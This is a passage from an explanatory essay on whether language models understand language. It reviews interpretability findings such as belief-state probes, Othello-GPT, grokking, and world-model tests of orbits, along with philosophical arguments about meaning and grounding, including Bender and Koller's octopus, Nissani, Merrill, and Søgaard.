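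Shanahan's claim that a bare model cannot be sensitive to truth needs qualifying. Writers are more likely to correct "The country south of Rwanda is Kenya" than the same sentence with "Burundi", so a mechanism that distinguished true sentences from false ones would help a model predict what comes next. This mechanism would follow what writers believe, so it would be wrong wherever they all were. But most people who know where Burundi is have also relied on what others wrote. For Shanahan, the important difference is that people could go and check. Whether a system can do that depends on what its developers have connected the model to.

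The description is strongest as an objection to attributing conscious comprehension. When a person says she is in pain, we normally have reason to believe her. But a language model has learned from many such reports, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that this plausibly explains why it can produce them, without supposing that it feels anything. So its reports are poor evidence that it has experiences, though they aren't evidence that it has none. Ruling out experience would require a further premise, such as that consciousness requires a body, which researchers dispute. A model's denial that it is conscious is no better as evidence, because it too comes from human text and from the answers its developers chose to reward.

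## What has been found inside the models

Researchers can't tell from next-token probabilities how a network computes them, so they have to examine the network directly. Many look for a world model, meaning internal states that track the situation a text describes and that the network uses to predict the next token. They have a mathematical reason to expect such states, since for many sources of text the best prediction depends on something that isn't explicit in the text.

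### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose a machine prints x's and y's and is always in one of two states, A or B. It prints x with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. We know these probabilities, but we see only the tokens, not the state.

If the two states are equally likely at the start and the machine prints x, Bayes' rule gives

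P(A | x) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is in state A for the next token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next token is x is therefore

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644

We can repeat these steps after every token. The last column of the table shows the prediction of a bigram model, which uses only the latest token.

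| Tokens so far | Probability of state A | Probability that x comes next | Bigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| x, x | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| x, y | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| y, x | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ten x's, then y | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

After ten x's, a single y is more likely to be a fluke than a sign of state B, so x remains the better guess. The bigram model cannot account for this.

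The probabilities of the hidden states are called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that anything has beliefs. Here the belief state is a single number that contains everything in the context relevant to predicting future tokens. A table of counts would need an entry for each of the 1,048,576 possible contexts of 20 tokens, whereas a predictor that tracks the belief state only updates one number. Tracking is therefore an efficient way to predict well, but we have to look inside a network to find out whether it does this.

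### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in transformers trained on artificial sources. The general rule for updating a belief uses one table per token. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i prints the token and moves to state j. In the example above, the table for x has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the current belief, (0.5, 0.5), by this table gives (0.37, 0.13), and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives (0.74, 0.26).

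Their first source had three hidden states and three tokens. Since three probabilities must sum to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the source and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer after each sequence of tokens. They then used linear regression to predict each sequence's correct position in the triangle from weighted sums of those numbers. The predicted positions formed the fractal, which became sharper as training went on. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also placed the other 80% accurately. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every sequence at the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone wasn't creating the pattern.

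A second source repeatedly produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two matched. The first bit does not help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Training on next-token prediction can therefore lead a network to keep information that it needs only later. In the trained transformer, distances between internal states closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

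These sources had at most five hidden states. For ordinary language, Shai and colleagues expect the belief states to have more dimensions than the network has room for, so a model would have to compress them. They also read off the belief states without altering them, and say they did not test whether the transformers carry out Bayesian updating.

### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves determines the position of the discs, so an ideal predictor's belief state is that position. Working it out takes some effort, because one move can flip discs in several directions and a disc may change colour many times.

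Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network based on GPT-2 to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Li's team withheld all games with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the network still produced legal moves in them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines the released network, reports that its predictions were legal in 99.94% of positions.

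Li and colleagues trained probes to test whether the network tracked the state of the board. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact, such as whether a square is empty, from a network's internal numbers. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, classified squares as black, white or empty with about 76% to 79% accuracy. More complex probes reached up to 98%, but they can compute some of the answer themselves.

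In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved most of this doubt by changing what the probes predicted. Linear probes were almost perfectly accurate when trained to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is a sensible way to store the board, since the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

Even a high accuracy needs a baseline, because a probe could get some squares right without any record of flipped discs. For example, a square where nobody has played is always empty. *How High Is 0.6?* compares the probes with simple summaries of the game, the fullest of which is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. It concludes that the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probes classify discs from the players' perspective instead of as black or white.

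### Why changing a state is stronger evidence

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank, but the engine doesn't use the gauge. We could discover this by moving the needle to "empty" and seeing that the car keeps going. Similarly, a network might record the board as a by-product and choose its moves in some other way.

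Li and colleagues altered the numbers in the network's internal record of the board so that the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by erasing a disc from the record. Because the list of moves in the context had not changed, the altered record must have caused the new predictions, which a correlation between the record and the board could not have shown.

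Even when an intervention shows that a network can use a state, the network may not always use it. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network seemed to rely less on the board near the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules were enough by then. Later work found many such rules, including one that updates certain squares only when someone plays on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons also tracked how far the game had gone and made the network more likely to predict moves that are common at that stage.

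Othello-GPT is a good counterexample to the claim that anything that only predicts the next token must rely on surface statistics, because its predictions depend on an internal record of the game. But the network is small and deals only with a closed world of 64 squares, so we can't assume that a chatbot tracks the situations in its conversations equally well.

### How a network learned clock arithmetic

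In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. In another 2023 study, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on some of these sums and kept the rest for testing.

At first, the network behaved much like a table of counts. Its accuracy soon reached 100% on the training sums but stayed low on the test sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

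Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, so that 113 steps make a full circle, and combines the two angles with formulas from trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is highest when turning back by c steps from a + b leads to the starting point. In simplified form, the score is

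cos(2πk × (a + b − c) ÷ 113)

where k is the number of times that the angle goes round the circle as the number goes from 0 to 113. The remainder takes care of itself, because turning through a full circle changes nothing.

With k = 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish them clearly. With k = 40, 14 scores only −0.61, but some other wrong answers score close to 1. The network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

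To confirm that the network used this method, the researchers disabled the parts that carried it out and measured how well the rest performed. They also tested those parts with everything else disabled. By repeating these tests at different points in training, they found that grokking was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the clock method while keeping the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Test accuracy jumped in the last stage.

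The network lost those answers because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours compact methods. Without this kind of pressure, grokking did not occur consistently. Prediction can therefore produce such methods under suitable conditions, but does not always do so. The small transformer that Ranga and colleagues trained on number words never learned the much simpler pattern of remainders after division by 3.

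### Rhymes and sums in a large model

Researchers at Anthropic have developed ways to trace the steps their Claude models take to reach a particular answer. In one of their best-known examples, from Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features associated with "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

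This is planning in a modest sense. The model outputs one token at a time, but an internal state that represents a later word influences the words before it. The intervention is again important because it shows that "rabbit" affected the line, rather than being one of many associations with carrots that had no effect.

Claude's addition is less tidy than the clock method because it uses several routes at once. For 36 + 59, one route produces a rough total of about 92. Others compute how the total ends, including one that computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe similar parallel routes for facts. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route raises the scores of sports in general, including football, while another connects Jordan's name with basketball.

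None of these routes looks up what followed the exact context in a table. But schools don't teach addition through estimates like "around 92", and we might not think that a person who combined such rough clues understood arithmetic well.

### Good predictions with a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network's behaviour fits a single coherent world, whereas the findings so far came from looking for a mechanism and locating it. In 2024, they reported that a network trained on the turns in New York taxi journeys nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by those directions was incoherent and included streets that don't exist. A network can therefore be accurate on ordinary routes without having a correct map of the city.

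Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, extended the idea to physics. They simulated planets orbiting stars, wrote the planets' positions as tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

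Johannes Kepler could predict orbits in the seventeenth century because he had found that they were ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance:

force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of star) ÷ distance²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by training it further on examples of the force on a planet. If it already represented the masses and distances, it should have been able to learn the law from a limited number of examples, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × mass of planet)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model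 that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law.

Researchers also tested networks trained on Othello. If a network has learned to represent the game in terms of boards, it should learn new tasks about boards easily and treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello moves did no better at this than one that started from scratch. When the researchers trained another network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had wrong squares but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. They suggest that such networks learn "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

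This result is compatible with the earlier Othello results because the experiments measured different things. Li and Nanda and their colleagues showed that a network's record of the board affects which moves it predicts. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. A network could use its record to predict moves but not to learn a new task, and its understanding of the game would then be limited.

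### The orbits re-examined

Two studies from February 2026 dispute the conclusion about gravity, for different reasons. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network started training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. In the trained network, the internal lists of numbers for these tokens were only roughly in the right order. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters of points, and a network that represents space this poorly can hardly calculate distances.

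Liu and colleagues then trained networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and ran linear probes to test whether it represented the force on the planet or the shape of the ellipse. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
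|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two successive positions of a planet has to do something like Newton's calculation, using the positions to find the planet's velocity and the force to find how that velocity will change. With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate predictions, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so training only for prediction did not favor Newton's method.

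For Liu and colleagues, fitting ellipses falls short of scientific understanding because it doesn't capture the cause of the motion and may fail in unfamiliar situations. That is reasonable, but an ellipse is still a fact about the orbit and not a superficial pattern in the tokens. A network can have a world model without having the one that researchers hoped for. (This evidence comes from reading states off, though, and the simulation was simpler than the original.)

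Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before any further training. On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the correct values, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions. After further training on forces, the correlation for the network's own predictions was 0.05, and information about speed and distance had become harder to find in its deeper layers. The researchers think this happened because the additional training data was too narrow, since every star had the same mass.

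Further training can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues found that, in a simulation of exploding stars, the networks had learned almost nothing about the energy of the gas. One of them still did fairly well after further training, presumably because it learned the task during that training. Results after further training, good or poor, are therefore weak evidence about whether a network already had a world model.

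The evidence that the original network had learned gravity is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. The probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained Newton's inverse-square term plus a leftover term. Internò and colleagues also did not alter the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so the network may have encoded the force without using it to predict orbits. It is also a little surprising that training the network to output forces would make it forget them if it had organised its predictions around them. Vafa and colleagues could accept the new measurements and still conclude that the network was unable to apply the law to a new task.

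### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz arrange their three kinds of understanding in tiers and match each tier with mechanisms that researchers have found in networks.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a network connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, though the setting was far outside ordinary use.

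The next tier is understanding the state of the world, which connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can include tracking facts as they change, and Othello-GPT is the main example of this. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a single method replaces a collection of separate cases. The network that learned clock arithmetic reached this tier when it stopped relying on memorised sums.

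With the tiers, we can ask more specific questions than whether Claude understands, such as whether it has a general mechanism for a certain task and whether it used that mechanism on a given occasion. The evidence is uneven across the tiers. Researchers have found millions of features in large models, but the clearest cases of a changing world state and of a learned principle come from small networks trained on one narrow task.

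### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz heavily qualify their own account. A language model has what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some capture general principles, while others recall memorised text or follow crude rules of thumb. Many operate at once with little central control, and the output is their combined effect. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to an enormous committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

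In studies of logical reasoning, researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All vegetations are institutions". People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think they are better than models at noticing and overriding their shortcuts.

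Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from more general methods. They identified parameters that matter on average across many inputs and others that matter only for particular ones. Removing the second group made models worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but left most of their logical reasoning intact. The same network thus uses both memorisation and more general methods, and we can't tell from a correct answer which of them produced it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should not trust a model's answers as we would trust a person who had shown similar understanding.

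### Is any of this understanding?

One objection is that researchers may be reading too much into what they can decode. A climate model contains enough information to locate the jet streams, fast winds high in the atmosphere, but nobody would say it understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT's record of the board is simple enough for a linear probe to read, that its layout partly resembles the real board, and that altering it changes the network's moves. The last reply is the strongest. The layout is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it even in probes trained on random transformations of the moves.

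*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) raises another objection, about how far the Othello results extend. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took them to support the claim that language models build world models, and so understand the world to some extent. The paper accepts this if "understanding" just means using the representation that researchers found, within Othello. But a system can reason well with a map it already has and be unable to make a new one. Comparing Othello-GPT to a bright child may lead people to assume that it could also learn new distinctions as a child does, which the experiments did not test.

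Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. They cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different rule, as harder for language models than for people. That is out of date for the first version of the test, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). But the score doesn't show how the model solved the puzzles, so the question about mechanisms is still open for fluid understanding.

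The top tier also seems too easy to reach. A pocket calculator has a compact, general method for addition that works for sums nobody has entered before. If such a method is enough for principled understanding, the calculator has that understanding too. A defender could reply that the network found its method by itself, while engineers built the calculator's. But that is a difference in how they got their methods. If somebody copied the trained network's parameters into a new machine, the copy would have no history of learning, and it would be odd to say that only the original understood addition.

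It may be better to require that the method connect with the system's other abilities, such as explaining a sum, noticing a mistake or using the result to split a bill. The clock network has no other abilities. Large language models can do all three to some extent, but researchers have traced only a few of the mechanisms involved. They know much less about whether a model uses the same mechanism to add two numbers and to explain how addition works.

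## Whether patterns in text can fix what words mean

Real models give many wrong probabilities, and researchers understand only some of the mechanisms that produce them. To set those problems aside, suppose a model's probabilities for every token after every context exactly matched the source distribution. They would reflect how often people write "milk" after "coconut", and how people continue any remark about coconuts. The model might still lack any concept of what a coconut is. Whether one could be derived from the probabilities depends on how far the patterns in text determine what words mean.

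### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no system can learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, but it has never seen the islands. Once it can predict B's replies accurately, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

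The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but B used to praise A's ideas after similar messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller described this emergency to GPT-2, it wrote "You're not going to get away with this!"

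The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, namely what speakers use it to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, which means the marks, bytes or sounds themselves.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.

If these are true, a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

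Some critics reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that it rules out understanding *by definition* for any system that deals only with forms. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that whether text is enough for understanding depends on the sense of "understanding". Text is obviously enough for knowing how a language is structured, and obviously not enough for acting in the world, which also requires motor skills. Bender and Koller reply that a definition without a link to anything outside language would ignore what language is for. That seems right for "coconut", but less so for "seventeen" or "therefore", whose meanings depend mostly on their connections with other words.

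Training data contain only form, but the world has influenced that form. Programmers write tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. They expect their assertions to pass, so the text contains evidence about what the code does. Bender and Koller accept this, but they think the learner would need a built-in ability to recognise and interpret tests. It's not clear why, since a network that worked out the value of x would predict the end of the assertion better even if it had no notion of a test. English works similarly to some extent, because people usually try to write true sentences.

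Bender and Koller support their claim that form is not enough to learn meaning partly with evidence about how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants can learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. These findings are weak evidence about what a perfect learner could extract from unlimited text.

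The bear story has held up least well. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the argument treats the octopus as an analogue of a large language model. But the octopus has only overheard two people, while models are trained on what millions of people wrote about bears and sticks, and a current assistant would presumably give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller say the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always find new things to talk about and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That assumes the octopus can only memorise, whereas trained networks also predict well in contexts that never occurred in their training text.

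But sensible advice wouldn't prove that the octopus knew what "stick" refers to. The three premises don't depend on the bear example, and the most important is that form doesn't determine meaning.

### Two worlds with the same text

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) defends that premise with what he calls an "ambiguity barrier". He treats a language as a one-to-one mapping between concepts and words, ignoring synonyms and words with several meanings. Speakers' concepts influence which word comes next, and a language model learns only the resulting conditional probabilities.

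Nissani then imagines two communities in very different worlds, such as humans and intelligent ants, who have no concepts in common. The two might still have the same number of concepts, and so the same number of words. Since the choice of sounds and letters is arbitrary, they might use the same words. The conditional probabilities of those words might also be equal in both languages, or as close to equal as we like. A model trained on the humans' text would then be the same as one trained on the ants' text, and nothing in it could determine whether a word stood for the human concept or the ant one. Nissani concludes that the model's words are "totally detached" from their meanings.

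In a very small language, texts with different meanings can easily have the same statistical patterns. Suppose one community writes only sentences like "Ada is heavier than Bo", and another uses the same sentences to record who is older. Both relations put people in order, so the two sets of texts could have identical probabilities. From the texts alone, a reader could work out that "heavier" stands for an ordering, but not which one.

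In English, "heavier" also occurs with "lift", "kilograms" and "sink". The other community would need a counterpart for each of these words, with the right connections to all the others. To estimate roughly how likely this is, suppose that each language has 1,000 words and that any two words are equally likely to be associated or not, independently of the other pairs. There are 499,500 pairs, and the chance that any way of matching the two vocabularies makes all of them agree is less than 1 in 10^147,000. This figure is far too extreme, because real worlds are not random like this and two of them may well share orderings, causes and numbers. But English has many more than 1,000 words, and Nissani needs the probabilities to agree after whole contexts, not just for pairs.

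Nissani acknowledges that a match may be very improbable. He argues from the principle "what exists, is possible" that if one language has certain probabilities, another could have them too. But the existence of English shows only that its probabilities are possible for speakers with *our* concepts. Perhaps only speakers with concepts of number, time and cause could produce text with all the patterns of English, in which case the ants would share some of our concepts.

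If a match is possible but extremely improbable, the argument no longer shows that text leaves meaning open in practice. An archaeologist who deciphers an ancient script also relies on no second reading fitting equally well. For a reader who could inspect both worlds, the text would be overwhelming evidence about which one it described, but a model trained only on text can't inspect either. Even if its probabilities fit our world and no other, we still need to explain what makes its words *about* our world.

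### What an ideal reader could recover

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, the computer scientists Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) also proved theorems about what can be learned from text. They considered a learner that can make any finite number of queries, each checking whether two expressions have the same value in a particular context. The answers represent what a learner might gather from assertions in unlimited text. The learner must use these answers to build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then use the representations of two expressions to determine whether they have the same value in any given context.

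A learner can work out which expressions have the same value if each expression's value is the same wherever it occurs, as with "2 + 6" in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents each expression by the position in that order of the first string with the same value. For both "2 + 6" and "3 + 5", that string is "8", so they get the same representation, although the learner never finds out what eight is.

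Learning what expressions mean from text can be impossible if their values vary with the context. In Merrill and colleagues' example, a program checks whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to represent the expression "n is less than M" so that a second program can tell, for any n, whether it has the same value as "true". Suppose the learner has asked about various values of n, the largest of which was 1,000, and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the answer for n = 1,001 would be no. The same problem arises however many questions the learner asks.

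This theorem is less damaging to language models than it sounds. It requires the learner to be right for every n, however large. If we care only about numbers up to a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining range. More importantly, someone who ran the programs and watched the output would face the same problem, since running one for a particular n gives the same yes or no. Finitely many observations can't settle an unlimited number of cases, even for a learner who can see and act in the world. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to understand than code.

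A later paper by Merrill and others, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), has a more positive result. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". The result assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right, that writers tell the truth, and that they weigh the information in a further sentence against the effort of writing it. Such writers rarely add what they have already conveyed. Sentence x then entails sentence y if and only if

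P(y | x) ÷ P(end | x) = P(y | y) ÷ P(end | y)

where "end" means that the text stops. If x entails y, then adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. Comparing it with stopping, which also adds no information, corrects for how much else the writer may have to say.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that for every 100 texts that stop after "Rex is a dog", one repeats the sentence. The right-hand side is then 0.01. If writers also add "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle" once for every 100 times they stop there, the two sides are equal, and "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". After "Rex is brown", they might add "Rex is a dog" 20 times for every 100 times they stop, because it tells readers something new. The left-hand side is then 0.20, so "Rex is brown" doesn't entail "Rex is a dog".

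In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to trained models and many sets of sentence pairs. The test detected entailment well above chance, though not perfectly. However, a relatively *high* probability for the second sentence indicated entailment, whereas the theory required a low one. The researchers concluded that the original derivation hadn't properly allowed for redundancy in human writing. People restate their points, and they often finish an argument with a conclusion that its premises already entail.

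The probabilities therefore contain information about entailment, but the researchers needed pairs with known answers to work out how to extract it. Even a perfect test for entailment would recover only relations between sentences. For example, "Ada is heavier than Bo" and "Bo is heavier than Cy" together entail "Ada is heavier than Cy", and they would still do so if "heavier" meant "older".

### Five positions and a sixth

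Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. Søgaard also distinguishes two possible sources of reference, if models have it: their internal structure and their connections with people.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
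|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because the model's words descend from people's use of them |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, from both internal structure and communicative chains |

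He classes Bender and Koller's view as "syntax only" but suspects that they actually accept "inference only". He argues that a model too small to memorise its training text has to predict it instead, and that predicting well requires capturing inferences, for example that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn similarity of meaning and a kind of "deep syntax" from form. They don't call this meaning, so the disagreement here is largely about how to use the word "meaning".

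Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning lies in its role among other words and concepts, and they point out that many meaningful words have no discernible referent. A perfect model of text would then capture most of the meaning of "postpone". But in the tiny language of comparisons, "heavier" has the same role whether it means heavier or older, so its role there can't be all of its meaning. The account is more plausible for a full language, where "heavier" and "older" would have different roles.

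Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, tries to explain how training could find these roles. He compares training to working out which switch controls which light by flipping them one at a time. In his example, "the English word 'dog' translates to the German" continues with "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the continuation to "chien", replacing "dog" with "cat" changes it to "Katze", and replacing "word" with "token" leaves it the same. A model that misses any of this will predict some of the sentences badly, so it tends to learn which words matter as training lowers the loss. Pietsch thinks this lets a model determine meaning "to a certain extent".

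With perfect conditional probabilities, we could measure all such differences by changing one word in a context and comparing the two distributions. But real training text may not separate these differences. If the only other sentence were "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'", three words would have changed at once, and the model would have no data to separate their effects.

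A word can also make a difference to a prediction without standing for a cause. In Pietsch's example, rain makes a street wet, and raincoats are a less reliable sign that the street is wet. He argues that training should teach a model to ignore the raincoats. That is right if the text mentions the rain, but if it mentions only raincoats, a perfect predictor should use them. Pietsch's account therefore supports a rich inferential semantics more clearly than it supports knowledge of causes, and it doesn't explain reference.

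The argument that a language model's internal structure can give its words reference rests on comparisons with other models. Image models represent pictures as lists of numbers, and language models represent words the same way. The list for a word may not resemble the list for the matching picture, but the two sets of lists can be arranged similarly, with dogs closer to wolves than to lorries in both. Søgaard cites studies in which a linear transformation converts one arrangement into the other, sometimes learned without any examples of which word goes with which picture. Researchers have also used this method to build bilingual dictionaries from separate texts in two languages. Bender and Koller conceded in 2020 that accurate translation learned this way would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation doesn't require understanding.

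*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses such results to argue, against an updated "statistician octopus", that the statistics of text can encode an implicit connection with the world. The results do show that text preserves much of the structure of visible things. But the comparison requires images, and an octopus that never surfaces has none to compare with its words. The alignment shows that its words would be easy to connect to the world, not that they are already connected. Søgaard himself claims only "weak" reference on this evidence, meaning a link to some other representation of the world, such as an image model's.

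Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) look outside the model for what makes its words refer. A name usually refers to someone because people gave that person the name and others picked it up from them, not because each speaker can describe its bearer. Likewise, a model's "Burundi" could refer to Burundi because the model got the word from people who used it to refer to that country. This also answers the puzzle about the ants. The human-trained model's words would be about our world because we wrote its training text, even if an identical model had learned from the ants.

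Søgaard objects that this makes understanding too easy to achieve. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection with human writers as a good model. The objection is convincing about understanding but less so about reference. When a printing press prints "Burundi", the word refers to the country, but nobody thinks the press knows anything about it. Inherited reference can likewise explain what a model's words are about without implying that the model understands them. Søgaard's combined position is sensible, since he thinks internal structure suits concepts such as colours, while communicative chains suit proper names.

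### Images, feedback and action

Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn meaning from data that connect words with the world, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Researchers call this connection "grounding".

Captioned images connect some words to the things they refer to. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model has English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing to connect them. They think it could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. With enough captions, a model could learn to pick out a coconut. The images would also distinguish our world from the ants'. But no photograph shows what "nevertheless" means, so a model would have to learn such words mainly from other words. A model trained on captioned images still estimates conditional probabilities,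 with pictures as part of the context.

Whether human feedback matters is more disputed. Patrick Butlin (2021), and Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), think it can give chatbots a kind of reference that pretrained models lack. One of Butlin's reasons is that a chatbot can defer to people who know better. Søgaard replies that a pretrained model also learns from experts, through what they write. He then imagines a model already so good at conversation that feedback training changes none of its parameters. The versions before and after this training are identical, so he finds it absurd that the later one and its copies would understand while the earlier one and its copies would not.

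People who think reference depends on history can accept this example, since history also distinguishes a real banknote from a perfect forgery. But the example shows that, on their view, feedback could change what a model's words refer to without changing anything the model can do. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* similarly argues that training on feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core semantic abilities largely unaffected, because earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it.

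Feedback adds a kind of evidence that Bender and Koller considered missing. If a person marks a response as what she wanted, the mark is a clue to what she meant by her request. But if both the request and the response are text, the mark doesn't show the model the objects that the words refer to.

The benefit of letting a model act is clearest for programming languages. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they argue that a model couldn't learn to execute programs from code alone. If developers let a model run programs and train it on the results, it gets examples of that function. In Bender and Koller's coconut catapult example, the equivalent would be a robot that tries to build the catapult and finds out when it has picked up the wrong thing. Most words don't stand for anything a robot can pick up, though, so a model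 would still have to learn many of them from text, as people do with "quark".
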